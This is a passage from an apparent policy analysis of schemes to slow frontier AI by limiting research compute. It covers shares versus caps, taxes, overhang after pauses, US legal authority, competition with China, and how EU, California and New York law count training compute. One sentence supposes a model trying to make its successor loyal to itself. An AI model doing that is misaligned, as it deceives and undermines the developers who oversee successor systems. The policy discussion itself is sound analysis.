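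A threshold based on the rate of improvement could give some warning. The biological threshold is an event that the policy exists to prevent, so waiting for it would be too late unless it happened in a controlled test. The plan also leaves most of the classification undone. IFP names where resources should go, but an official would still have to decide which of a company's projects had crossed the line and how strong the encouragement should be. But the plan would impose little burden if the danger never materialises, and IFP points out that capability could still grow much faster than it does today without reaching the thresholds.

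### Shares and absolute amounts

The faster a company adds chips, the faster a limit stated as a share of its compute loosens. The table shows this for a company that starts with 1 million H100-equivalents and triples its fleet every year. It compares a 5 per cent share for capability research with a fixed cap set at the same starting level.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
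| Whole fleet | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| Research chips under a 5% share | 50,000 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Research chips under a fixed cap | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| The fixed cap as a share of the fleet | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |

If the fleet grows steadily, the 5 per cent share allows about 91,000 chip-years of research during the first year, compared with 50,000 under the cap. If the company used 60 per cent of its fleet, or 600,000 chips, for development before the rule, it would have that many research chips again under the share after two years and three months. To keep the number of research chips at 50,000, the regulator would have to raise the two floors from a combined 95 per cent to 98.3 per cent after one year and 99.4 per cent after two. The AI Futures Project intends the floors to be adjustable, but it would adjust them in response to measured capability, so some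 of the extra growth would already have happened by then.

A fixed cap doesn't stop capability from growing either. If training methods improve threefold a year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the same 50,000 chips achieve three times as much after a year. Under the 5 per cent share, the company would also have three times as many chips, so it would achieve nine times as much. To cancel the improvement in methods, the cap would have to shrink by two-thirds each year. The real figures would probably be lower, because the improvement comes partly from the research that the cap restricts.

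The choice also affects competition between companies. Suppose one has 2 million chips and another has 400,000. A 5 per cent share gives them 100,000 and 20,000 research chips, so the leader stays five times as large. With a fixed cap of 50,000 each, the smaller company can catch up. Calero notes that fixed caps bind only the leaders and let followers converge on them, which is worse for some risks because more companies end up near the frontier. A fixed cap per company also gives a large developer a reason to split into several legal entities, each with its own allowance. A percentage share doesn't, because the entities' allowances would add up to what the original company had.

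Shares instead encourage a company to build a larger fleet. If at least 70 per cent of chips must serve customers and 25 per cent must go to safety, each additional research chip requires fourteen more for customers and five more for safety. A company that badly wants to do research could sell inference below cost to get customers to use the fourteen. Customers would benefit from the low prices, but the larger fleet would be a problem if the rule ever ended.

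A limit set as an absolute amount controls the pace of research better than one set as a share. But officials can apply a share to companies of any size without first working out how much research is acceptable, which matters in an emergency. A regulator could also set both limits and apply whichever is smaller.

### Caps and taxes

Calero combines caps with taxes because harms grow in different ways. Some, such as, in his view, the risk of catastrophe, jump once a quantity passes a certain point, and a cap directly keeps the quantity below that point. He puts unemployment among the harms that rise smoothly, where a slightly wrong quantity does only slightly more harm and a tax lets companies decide which uses are worth paying for.

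With a cap, the regulator knows how much research compute companies can use but not what the limit will cost them. With a tax, it knows the added cost per unit of compute but not how much companies will use. Suppose a chip-year costs $20,000 and the tax adds another $20,000. A company will skip research that it expects to be worth $30,000 per chip-year. If better AI researchers then double the value of that work to $60,000, the company will pay the tax and go ahead, and the regulator will have to raise the tax to deter it again.

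Calero counts this partly as an advantage, because a tax relieves some of the pressure that a fixed cap would hold back. But he acknowledges that the tax becomes less effective over time. It may also do least to restrain the most dangerous uses. Taxes normally do well at leaving the most valuable uses alone, but a company whose AI systems are about to take over its research would probably value extra compute more than anyone else. Calero notes that those willing to pay most would then also be those who create the most risk. Tradable permits, which governments have used for carbon emissions, have the same problem. A tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it, but a FLOP is more dangerous at a frontier developer than at a start-up, and trading would move permits from the start-up to the frontier developer. This argues for capping the largest developers and taxing smaller ones, as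 Calero's scheme does.

### Overhang after a pause

While a limit is in force, chips and training methods keep improving, and companies may keep buying chips. This creates an overhang, a gap between what developers have built and what they could now build. When the limit ends, developers can close much of that gap quickly.

A six-month pause on large training runs shows how this works. If a company's fleet triples each year, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. If methods also improve threefold a year, that adds another factor of 1.7. The first run after the pause could therefore match one with three times the compute of the last run before it. Without the pause, the company might have made the same gain in several smaller steps, with time to study each model.

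Calero is especially concerned with what he calls a critical window, the range of capability just below the dangerous level, where preparation is most useful. A pause that ends before this window does little good, and can do harm if the catching-up happens inside it. An overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce, because reaching the forbidden level becomes cheaper, so more organisations can do it, and the reward for breaking the rule grows.

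The AI Futures Project's floors would also create an overhang. A company restricted to 5 per cent would have twenty times as many chips as it was allowed to use for capability research, and it could switch most of them to research the day after the rule ended. The group calls such compute "dry tinder" and worries about it mainly for international agreements, which could last for decades, and less for a domestic rule that might last a year.

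One remedy is to let the limit rise slowly instead of removing it all at once. Calero prefers this, and his cap on R&D compute also slows the improvement in training methods that adds to the overhang. Another is to restrict the sources of the overhang directly, as the MIRI treaty does by covering research on algorithms and chips. Calero thinks that stopping hardware progress or outside research would have very large economic and political drawbacks. He also notes that long limits may cause less trouble than short ones, because companies that expect years of slower progress buy fewer chips, and chip technology advances more slowly. Nobody knows how strong that effect would be, particularly while chips are scarce and other customers would buy any that the researchers gave up.

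### Slowing down at the wrong time

Since nobody knows where the critical window is, a limit may come too early. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing would be good at about the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. Some members think strict pacing today would clearly help and others think it would make little difference, but all favour a moderate trial so that governments and companies learn how to pace AI development.

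Scher and colleagues think waiting is the greater mistake, because developers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, a government would have to control inference as well as training, which is more intrusive. This is a strong point for anyone classifying compute, because the MIRI plan can leave the use of existing models unrestricted only because it assumes that none of them is dangerous to run.

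Because of this uncertainty, Calero proposes limits that officials can tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. In a reply to the LessWrong post *an ai slowdown is better than a pause*, a critic argued that this flexibility is no reason to prefer slowing to stopping, because governments can end a premature pause and let capability grow slowly. The critic is right as long as governments do keep growth slow after the pause. Most of Calero's case against pauses concerns short ones followed by a return to full speed, and he accepts that a pause would be right if danger arrived suddenly and without warning signs.

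The AI Futures Project's main objection to its own floors is also about timing. Keeping the share constant gains most of the extra time while capabilities are still fairly low. The group would rather have that time later, when the danger is greater and more capable systems could help with safety research. A constant share also applies equally to careful and careless research. If a company discovers that a model is trying to make its successor loyal to itself, it should withdraw that model, and cutting compute is a poor substitute.

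The group therefore thinks that a limit on risk would be the best scheme if someone could run it well. Several outside organisations would have employee-level access to each company and estimate the chance that its operations would cause an irreversible catastrophe in the coming period. The government would take a weighted average and set a maximum. The group's example is about 1 per cent per month for each of three companies. If those risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in seventeen months is

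1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 0.40

The exponent is three companies times seventeen months. This matches the 40 per cent total risk in the group's example, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The group calls the threshold enormously high, and chose it because it assumed the United States would act alone and try to stay ahead of China.

Under such a limit, unlike under the 70 and 25 per cent floors, a company could earn more freedom by using a safer but less efficient kind of model or by paying for better monitoring. But the assessors would be estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, and nobody could check most of their estimates afterwards. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a hostile government could press them for high ones against a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these problems and says that a poor version of the limit could displace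 rules that are harder to game.

Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes having AI forecasters make the estimates. They would have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, and would forecast specific events one to twelve months ahead. This might make the estimates faster and more consistent, but wouldn't show that they were right. The floors are more practical for now, since an auditor can show that a company devoted 62 per cent of its compute to customers instead of 70. The group says auditors would still have to identify where AI systems were doing AI research, so a risk limit would also require classification.

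### Legal authority

The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader who commented on the proposal disagreed. No federal statute mentions the allocation of compute. The government could try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled that it doesn't authorise peacetime tariffs, which suggests that the court would resist another novel use. It could also try the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The reader observed that the act is meant to increase factory production, whereas the government would be using it to make data centres do less. Lawfare similarly found that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories fit awkwardly with a dispute about AI safeguards, and reported that the act's most recent extension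 ran only through September 2026. The reader estimated that a new statute and its rules would take four to six years.

Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the government, even without a specific law, already stops companies from releasing models. The Center for American Progress describes the Trump administration's use of export controls against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The executive branch can therefore put a great deal of pressure on a company, which may be enough for a short halt. But auditors have to keep checking a floor of 70 per cent, and a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away. The AI Futures Project itself says that creating an agency able to compel audits might require an act of Congress.

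Some bills would provide part of the authority needed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would suit a temporary pause better than a permanent division of compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence altogether. Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, sets a limit based on time instead of compute. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could be used to help develop its successor.

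A bill has poor prospects while President Trump, who has called warnings of AI catastrophe a hoax, can veto it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety rules but considers their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

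The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* welcomes the likely veto and warns that any law giving officials wide discretion to shut down a model invites abuse. It calls for objective, clear-cut thresholds. Fixed shares and caps meet that standard better than IFP's thresholds or a limit on estimated risk, and Forethought's rule about a developer's aims meets it least well.

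### Competition from China

The plans from the AI Futures Project, Calero and IFP could all begin with the United States alone. How long that could last depends on how quickly Chinese developers would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take about six months if the United States stopped, and conclude that only an agreement including China is worth having. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese companies would have no new American models to learn from. Casar makes the same argument for a pause. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* also quotes a Republican congressman, Brett Guthrie, who rejects the idea of limiting America and expecting China to follow.

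The severity of the limit matters as much as its duration. ChinaTalk reports an estimate that the top American developers have about sixteen times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Suppose both now use 60 per cent of it for development, and the Chinese change nothing. If the Americans cut their share to 30 per cent, their advantage in development compute would fall from sixteenfold to eightfold. If they cut it to 5 per cent, the advantage would fall to about 1.3-fold, and with IFP's estimate of a tenfold advantage for the country as a whole, the Chinese would have slightly more. American developers would still start with better models and methods, so they wouldn't lose the lead at once. But a 5 per cent limit would be hard to maintain alone for much longer than the year that the AI Futures Project has in mind.

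The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if China came close. It adds that racing may not protect the lead, because American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. Time spent on security could leave the United States further ahead later. This is plausible, but only if the companies use the time that way, and neither the 70 nor the 25 per cent floor requires them to.

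An international version would avoid the problem of acting alone, but the countries would have to agree on the classes. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the AI Futures Project imagines such an agreement between the United States and China. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario explains in detail how each side would see the other's compute, but gives no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. When the two governments in the scenario disagree about a new training method, their leaders bargain and threaten until one gives way. One of the scenario's authors replied that handling such cases one at a time would still improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals. The MIRI treaty does include a procedure, in which its agency classifies research and its executive council votes on exceptions. But the council's only initial members are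 the United States and China, so a two-thirds vote requires both to agree.

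## Counting the training compute of one model under present law

None of these five schemes is in force, but AI laws in the European Union, California and New York already include a smaller classification. They apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so someone has to decide which compute counts toward that total. Developers may use any amount of compute under these laws, but crossing the threshold brings extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. Anyone drafting a cap on training runs would also have to decide which compute to count.

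### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any large-scale risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also apply these requirements to a model trained with less compute.

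These duties have applied since August 2025. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An amendment of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) reports that it did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

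The Act's preamble has only a short passage on what to count. It uses a purpose test, covering compute for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets a general rule closer to a destination test, under which developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

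Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts, as does compute used to generate synthetic data, unless the data is public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission doesn't mention rollouts by name, but a developer would presumably have to count all of them too, including those it discards. A developer that merges the weights of several models must count the compute used to train each one.

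The Commission leaves out several other uses of compute:

- Evaluations and other purely diagnostic work.
- Training a reward model, which scores rollouts during reinforcement learning.
- Training the teacher in distillation, a method in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger one.
- Work that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to more efficient training methods.

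The total therefore includes compute used to generate discarded samples but excludes most discarded runs. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the failed run's compute doesn't count because nothing from that run remains in the model, even though staff may have learned something from it. If the developer restarts from a saved copy of the weights, the compute used to produce that copy counts.

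The words "by humans" matter more now than when the Commission published them in July 2025. If agents run the exploratory experiments, interpret the results and change the training code themselves, no human has learned from the experiments. The exclusion then arguably doesn't apply, and the experiments' compute would count toward the total under the general rule. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and it expects to revise the list as technology changes.

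Developers must estimate the total before the main pre-training run begins, and the Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁵.

A company that modifies another company's model normally takes on the legal duties for the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning won't reach. It may be too high to cover reasoning training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek used about a fifth of its base model's pre-training compute for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, and that the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 71 per cent. A company that did the same to someone else's model would be well below a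 third. The Commission could still hold it responsible, since the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality or risk, but the company would have little reason to expect that.

### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the European threshold. Developers of these models must publish a report when they deploy one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

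Under present law, a model's training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Integer operations count as well as floating-point ones, so a developer can't lower its total by switching to integer arithmetic.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now has the same rule, as the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) shows. The original version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). Legislators then repealed and replaced that version, and Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes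 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened a portal for companies and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

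Neither California's law nor New York's mentions synthetic data, discarded runs or teacher models. The phrase "original training run" suggests that a failed run doesn't count. A developer could also argue that generating data is neither a training run nor a modification. New York removed its distillation clause, which makes it harder to argue that a teacher model's compute counts by implication.

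In both states, it is unclear whether a company that modifies another company's model must count the compute used to train the original. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, gives the example of Airbnb fine-tuning Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. If Qwen's original training counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer even though AI development isn't its business. If it doesn't count, the law could fail to cover a company that builds products on a very capable downloaded model. Developers also don't always publish how much compute they used, so Airbnb might be unable to work out the total.

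SB 53 only partly settles whose compute counts. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a frontier model and used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that Airbnb would have to use that much compute itself. But the threshold includes "the original training run" without specifying whose run that is, so a court could decide that another developer's compute counts too. Curl would count all the compute but apply the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business.

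| Compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, except for training the reward model | Counts, but neither law mentions rollouts |
| Synthetic data | Counts unless public, including rejected samples | Not mentioned |
| Discarded runs | Don't count if only people learned from them | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
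| Modification by another company | Duties normally begin above a third of the original compute | Unclear whether the original compute counts |

California may clarify some of this soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. The department took public comments until June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

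### A distilled model on both sides of the threshold

The treatment of teachers can decide whether a law applies to a model at all. Take a student model with 20 billion parameters (another word for weights) that trains on 8 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads text. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the student's own training takes

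6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP

Suppose the teacher has 300 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which took 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. To produce the student's training labels, the teacher also processes the student's 8 trillion tokens and calculates the probability of each possible next token. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The table also shows the same student with a larger teacher, which has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

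| Compute included in the student's total | 300-billion-parameter teacher | 1-trillion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9.6 × 10²³ | 9.6 × 10²³ |
| The above, plus running the teacher | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| All of the above, plus training the teacher | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

Counting the smaller teacher's training moves the student from below the European threshold of 10²⁵ to above it. Counting the larger teacher's training does the same for the American threshold of 10²⁶. With the larger teacher, the student exceeds the European threshold even if the teacher's training is left out, because the Commission excludes only that training, and running a teacher to produce private training data appears to count under the general rule.

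Another passage in the same guidelines complicates the Commission's seemingly clear exclusion. In it, the Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and gives distillation as an example of why one model is hard to separate from the next. If a company distils its own frontier model, the student might therefore share the teacher's legal status, however low the student's own compute count. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the original model's compute does count for distilled versions. The exclusion is more specific and probably the better guide to counting compute, but a company in this position would be wise to ask the Commission.

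Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer, whether or not they release it. Curl worries that a developer could avoid the law by training a large teacher and releasing only the student, if the teacher's compute doesn't count toward the student's. That developer wouldn't have to publish a report on the student, but would still be subject to the law. The gap is wider for a company that distils someone else's model, since it may never have trained anything above the threshold. It may also be wider in Europe, where the AI Act doesn't cover models that a company uses only for research and development before putting them on the market.

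Counting the teacher in full would cause the opposite problem. A student with 1 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, would have a total above 10²⁵ FLOP because of its teacher, even if it could do very little. New York's abandoned clause was a reasonable compromise, because it covered distilled models but exempted cheap ones. It would still have needed a rule for which costs to count. If an H800 performs 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour and costs $2 an hour to rent, the student's own training costs about $2.2 million. Including the cost of running the larger teacher to produce labels raises the total to about $38 million, so the student would have qualified for the $5 million exemption only if that cost was excluded.

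### Epoch AI's objections

In their 2025 article, Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers criticised compute counts more broadly, using distillation as one example. Google DeepMind's parent company is subject to these laws. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and a simple total was a reasonable guide to what the model could do. Epoch AI makes three objections to relying on the total now.

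One problem is that some compute contributes much more to capability than the rest. The reasoning training and longer thinking that separated o1 from GPT-4o raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 per cent, with only a small amount of extra training compute. A model could therefore stay below a threshold and still be more capable than one above it. Moving the threshold doesn't solve this, because the mix of methods keeps changing.

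Developers also use compute in ways the totals omit. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took only 3 per cent of the compute. OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had other models write whole training environments, including the tasks, tools and marking schemes. The European guidelines count private synthetic data, but not the training of teachers and reward models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, counted pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data.

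The third objection is that a model's capability in use depends on more than its training. OpenAI's o3 performed considerably better with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same in both cases.

Epoch AI still suggests using a compute threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and then relying on benchmarks and expert testing. Compute is useful for this because developers allocate most of it before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. This is a good defence of a law that requires disclosure, because the testing can correct a misleading total. It is a weaker defence of a cap, which can stop a run before there is a model to test.

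### What experts proposed to the Joint Research Centre

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published a more detailed counting method by outside experts. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider compute the best available proxy for a model's capability before deployment, and would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, and the guidelines differ from it in several places.

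Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took 10¹¹. A rule that counted only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of the compute. Their rule includes the compute used to choose moves because the moves came from AlphaGo Zero's current play and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

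Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to create a dataset that developers could reuse for other models. One of their cases is Tülu 405B, an open language model whose developers had several models answer a set of prompts and another model grade the answers. They leave out the compute used for this because they consider the answers and grades largely reusable, whereas the Commission would count it if the data weren't public. The Commission's count tracks capability more closely. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, a company could use enormous amounts of compute to create a private set of training problems, use the set for every model it builds and never count that compute. But their rule is easier to apply, since nobody has to trace where each dataset came from.

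They count a teacher's labels, so they would arrive at the figure in the middle row of the distillation table. This fits their criteria slightly awkwardly, because a teacher's labels for a fixed text don't depend on the student's current state.

The study also proposes that developers calculate the total twice, from the hardware they used and from the number of parameters and the amount of data, and report both figures. For 23 models, the two results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Regulators would use the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product. If one method gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵, the result is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, just above the European threshold. A large gap between the two figures would suggest that a developer had left something out.

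A further proposal would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 per cent of the compute. This is sensible arithmetically, because 20 per cent is about the size of the measurement error, but it is a risky guide to capability. The experts estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, but that DeepSeek spent around 20 per cent of R1's compute on post-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. The exemption could therefore cover most of the work that made R1 notable. Erben and colleagues would at least let the regulator ask for any exempted operation to be counted.

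The experts recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. Better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold over time, but the experts give more weight to the regulator's limited staff, who can't examine every older model above 10²⁵. The Commission can make this change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September.

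### Compute that no model's total includes

Even a perfect count for each model would leave out much of the work that increases capability. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments and then trains two models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. Neither model crosses the European threshold, and neither total includes the experiments, which used more than twice as much compute as both models together. The Commission could require the company to assign the experiments to models, but there is no obvious way to divide the compute used to develop a training method that later models will also use. Only a count of the whole company's R&D compute would include the experiments without dividing them among models.

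Adding up the training totals of a company's models can overstate how much compute the company used, because some of that compute is counted several times. Suppose a company trains a base model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes three versions of it, with another 10²⁴ FLOP each. Under the Californian rule, each version's total includes the base model's compute and comes to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The three totals add up to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although the company used only 2.3 × 10²⁵.

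The totals also exclude the compute a model uses once it is running, whether to answer a customer or to write code for its successor. A company could triple the number of agents working on its research without changing any figure these laws require it to calculate.

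## Dividing a whole company's compute

A rule that limits a company's research, or requires it to use a minimum share of its chips to serve customers, needs an account of all the company's compute. It is better to start with the company's total compute for some period and divide it than to add up the training totals of its models, which don't cover everything. Subtracting the compute that served people outside the company leaves its internal compute, which divides into final training runs, experiments, data generation, safety research, office work and idle chips.

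Working down from a company's total compute captures undeclared jobs, because they still appear in the remainder. However, the evidence gets worse at each step. Outsiders can estimate the total for several companies and the outside share for a few, but they know very little about how the remainder is divided.

### Choosing a unit

An accountant can measure compute in dollars, chip-hours, FLOP or energy, and the same company's research may take up quite different shares in each.

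Companies publish dollars, so outsiders usually start there. Denain and Wu turn FLOP back into chip-hours and multiply by the price of an hour:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They assume that an hour on an H800 costs between $1.50 and $3.00. At $2 an hour and 25 per cent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs $22 million. The same run could cost from $12 million to $56 million, using the most and least favourable values in their ranges for pre-training.

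Utilisation matters most when comparing different kinds of work. A million dollars buys 500,000 chip-hours at $2 each. At 25 per cent utilisation, those hours yield 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but at 5 per cent they yield only 8.9 × 10²², a fifth as much. Reinforcement learning tends to have low utilisation because much of it is inference. Denain and Wu put it at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and at 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix that describes their simulation. At 5 per cent, which falls within both ranges, 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost about $11 million. At 1 per cent it would cost $56 million, and at 20 per cent less than $3 million.

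Compute also varies in price. In the prospectus for its public share sale, as amended on 2 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that compute under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year ones (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its $9.9 billion total bill for compute and infrastructure (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*).

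The filing doesn't give the price difference, but suppose short-term chips cost twice as much per hour as the others. A company spends $50 million on each kind and serves customers with all the short-term chips and $20 million worth of the others. It spends 70 per cent of its money on customers but gives them only 60 per cent of its chip-hours. A minimum share for customers would therefore be easier to meet if it were set in dollars rather than chip-hours, and the company could meet the dollar minimum by choosing which chips to charge to which job.

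Chip-hours avoid this problem, but they don't account for differences in chip speed. By the specifications in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), one of Nvidia's GB200 chips equals 2.53 H100s. A company with 70 H100s serving customers and 30 GB200s doing research therefore devotes 70 per cent of its chips to customers, but only 48 per cent of its computing power. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this. However, the conversion uses peak speed, so it doesn't reflect differences in memory, which often limits how fast chips can generate text. The conversion also depends on numerical precision. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, twice the 16-bit figure Denain and Wu use for the H800.

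Energy is a convenient measure because a meter outside the building can record it, and some companies publish their power capacity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, from which Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Such estimates can be wrong for two reasons. First, the disclosed figure might cover only computing equipment or the whole facility including cooling, and whole-facility power is 1.1 to 1.7 times as high. Second, newer chips do more with each watt. On Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1.8 times as much computing power as one of H100s.

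Different units can therefore give very different results even for a whole company. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI. But in a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of the year, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the gap. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and so paid for only a few months of it. It relies heavily on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's. OpenAI may also have misjudged Anthropic's capacity.

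Chip-hours weighted by speed are probably best for a company's internal accounts. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period, so it requires no assumptions about prices or utilisation. If OpenAI ran its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for a year, it would have about 15 billion H100-hours to divide. FLOP are better for a limit on a single training run, where developers measure utilisation closely. Dollars are mainly useful to outsiders who have only spending figures.

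### Final runs as a share of research

Denain and Wu provide the best published evidence on how AI developers divide their research compute. They had earlier estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending, and were able to extend that work when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their R&D compute spending before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
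|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each Chinese company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because a company pays for the research months before a model comes out. They took each model's training compute from Epoch AI's database, or estimated a range where the developer had published too little. They then converted FLOP into dollars with the formula above and repeated the calculation 50,000 times, each time drawing different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts. They counted a base model's training only once if the company also released a fine-tuned version.

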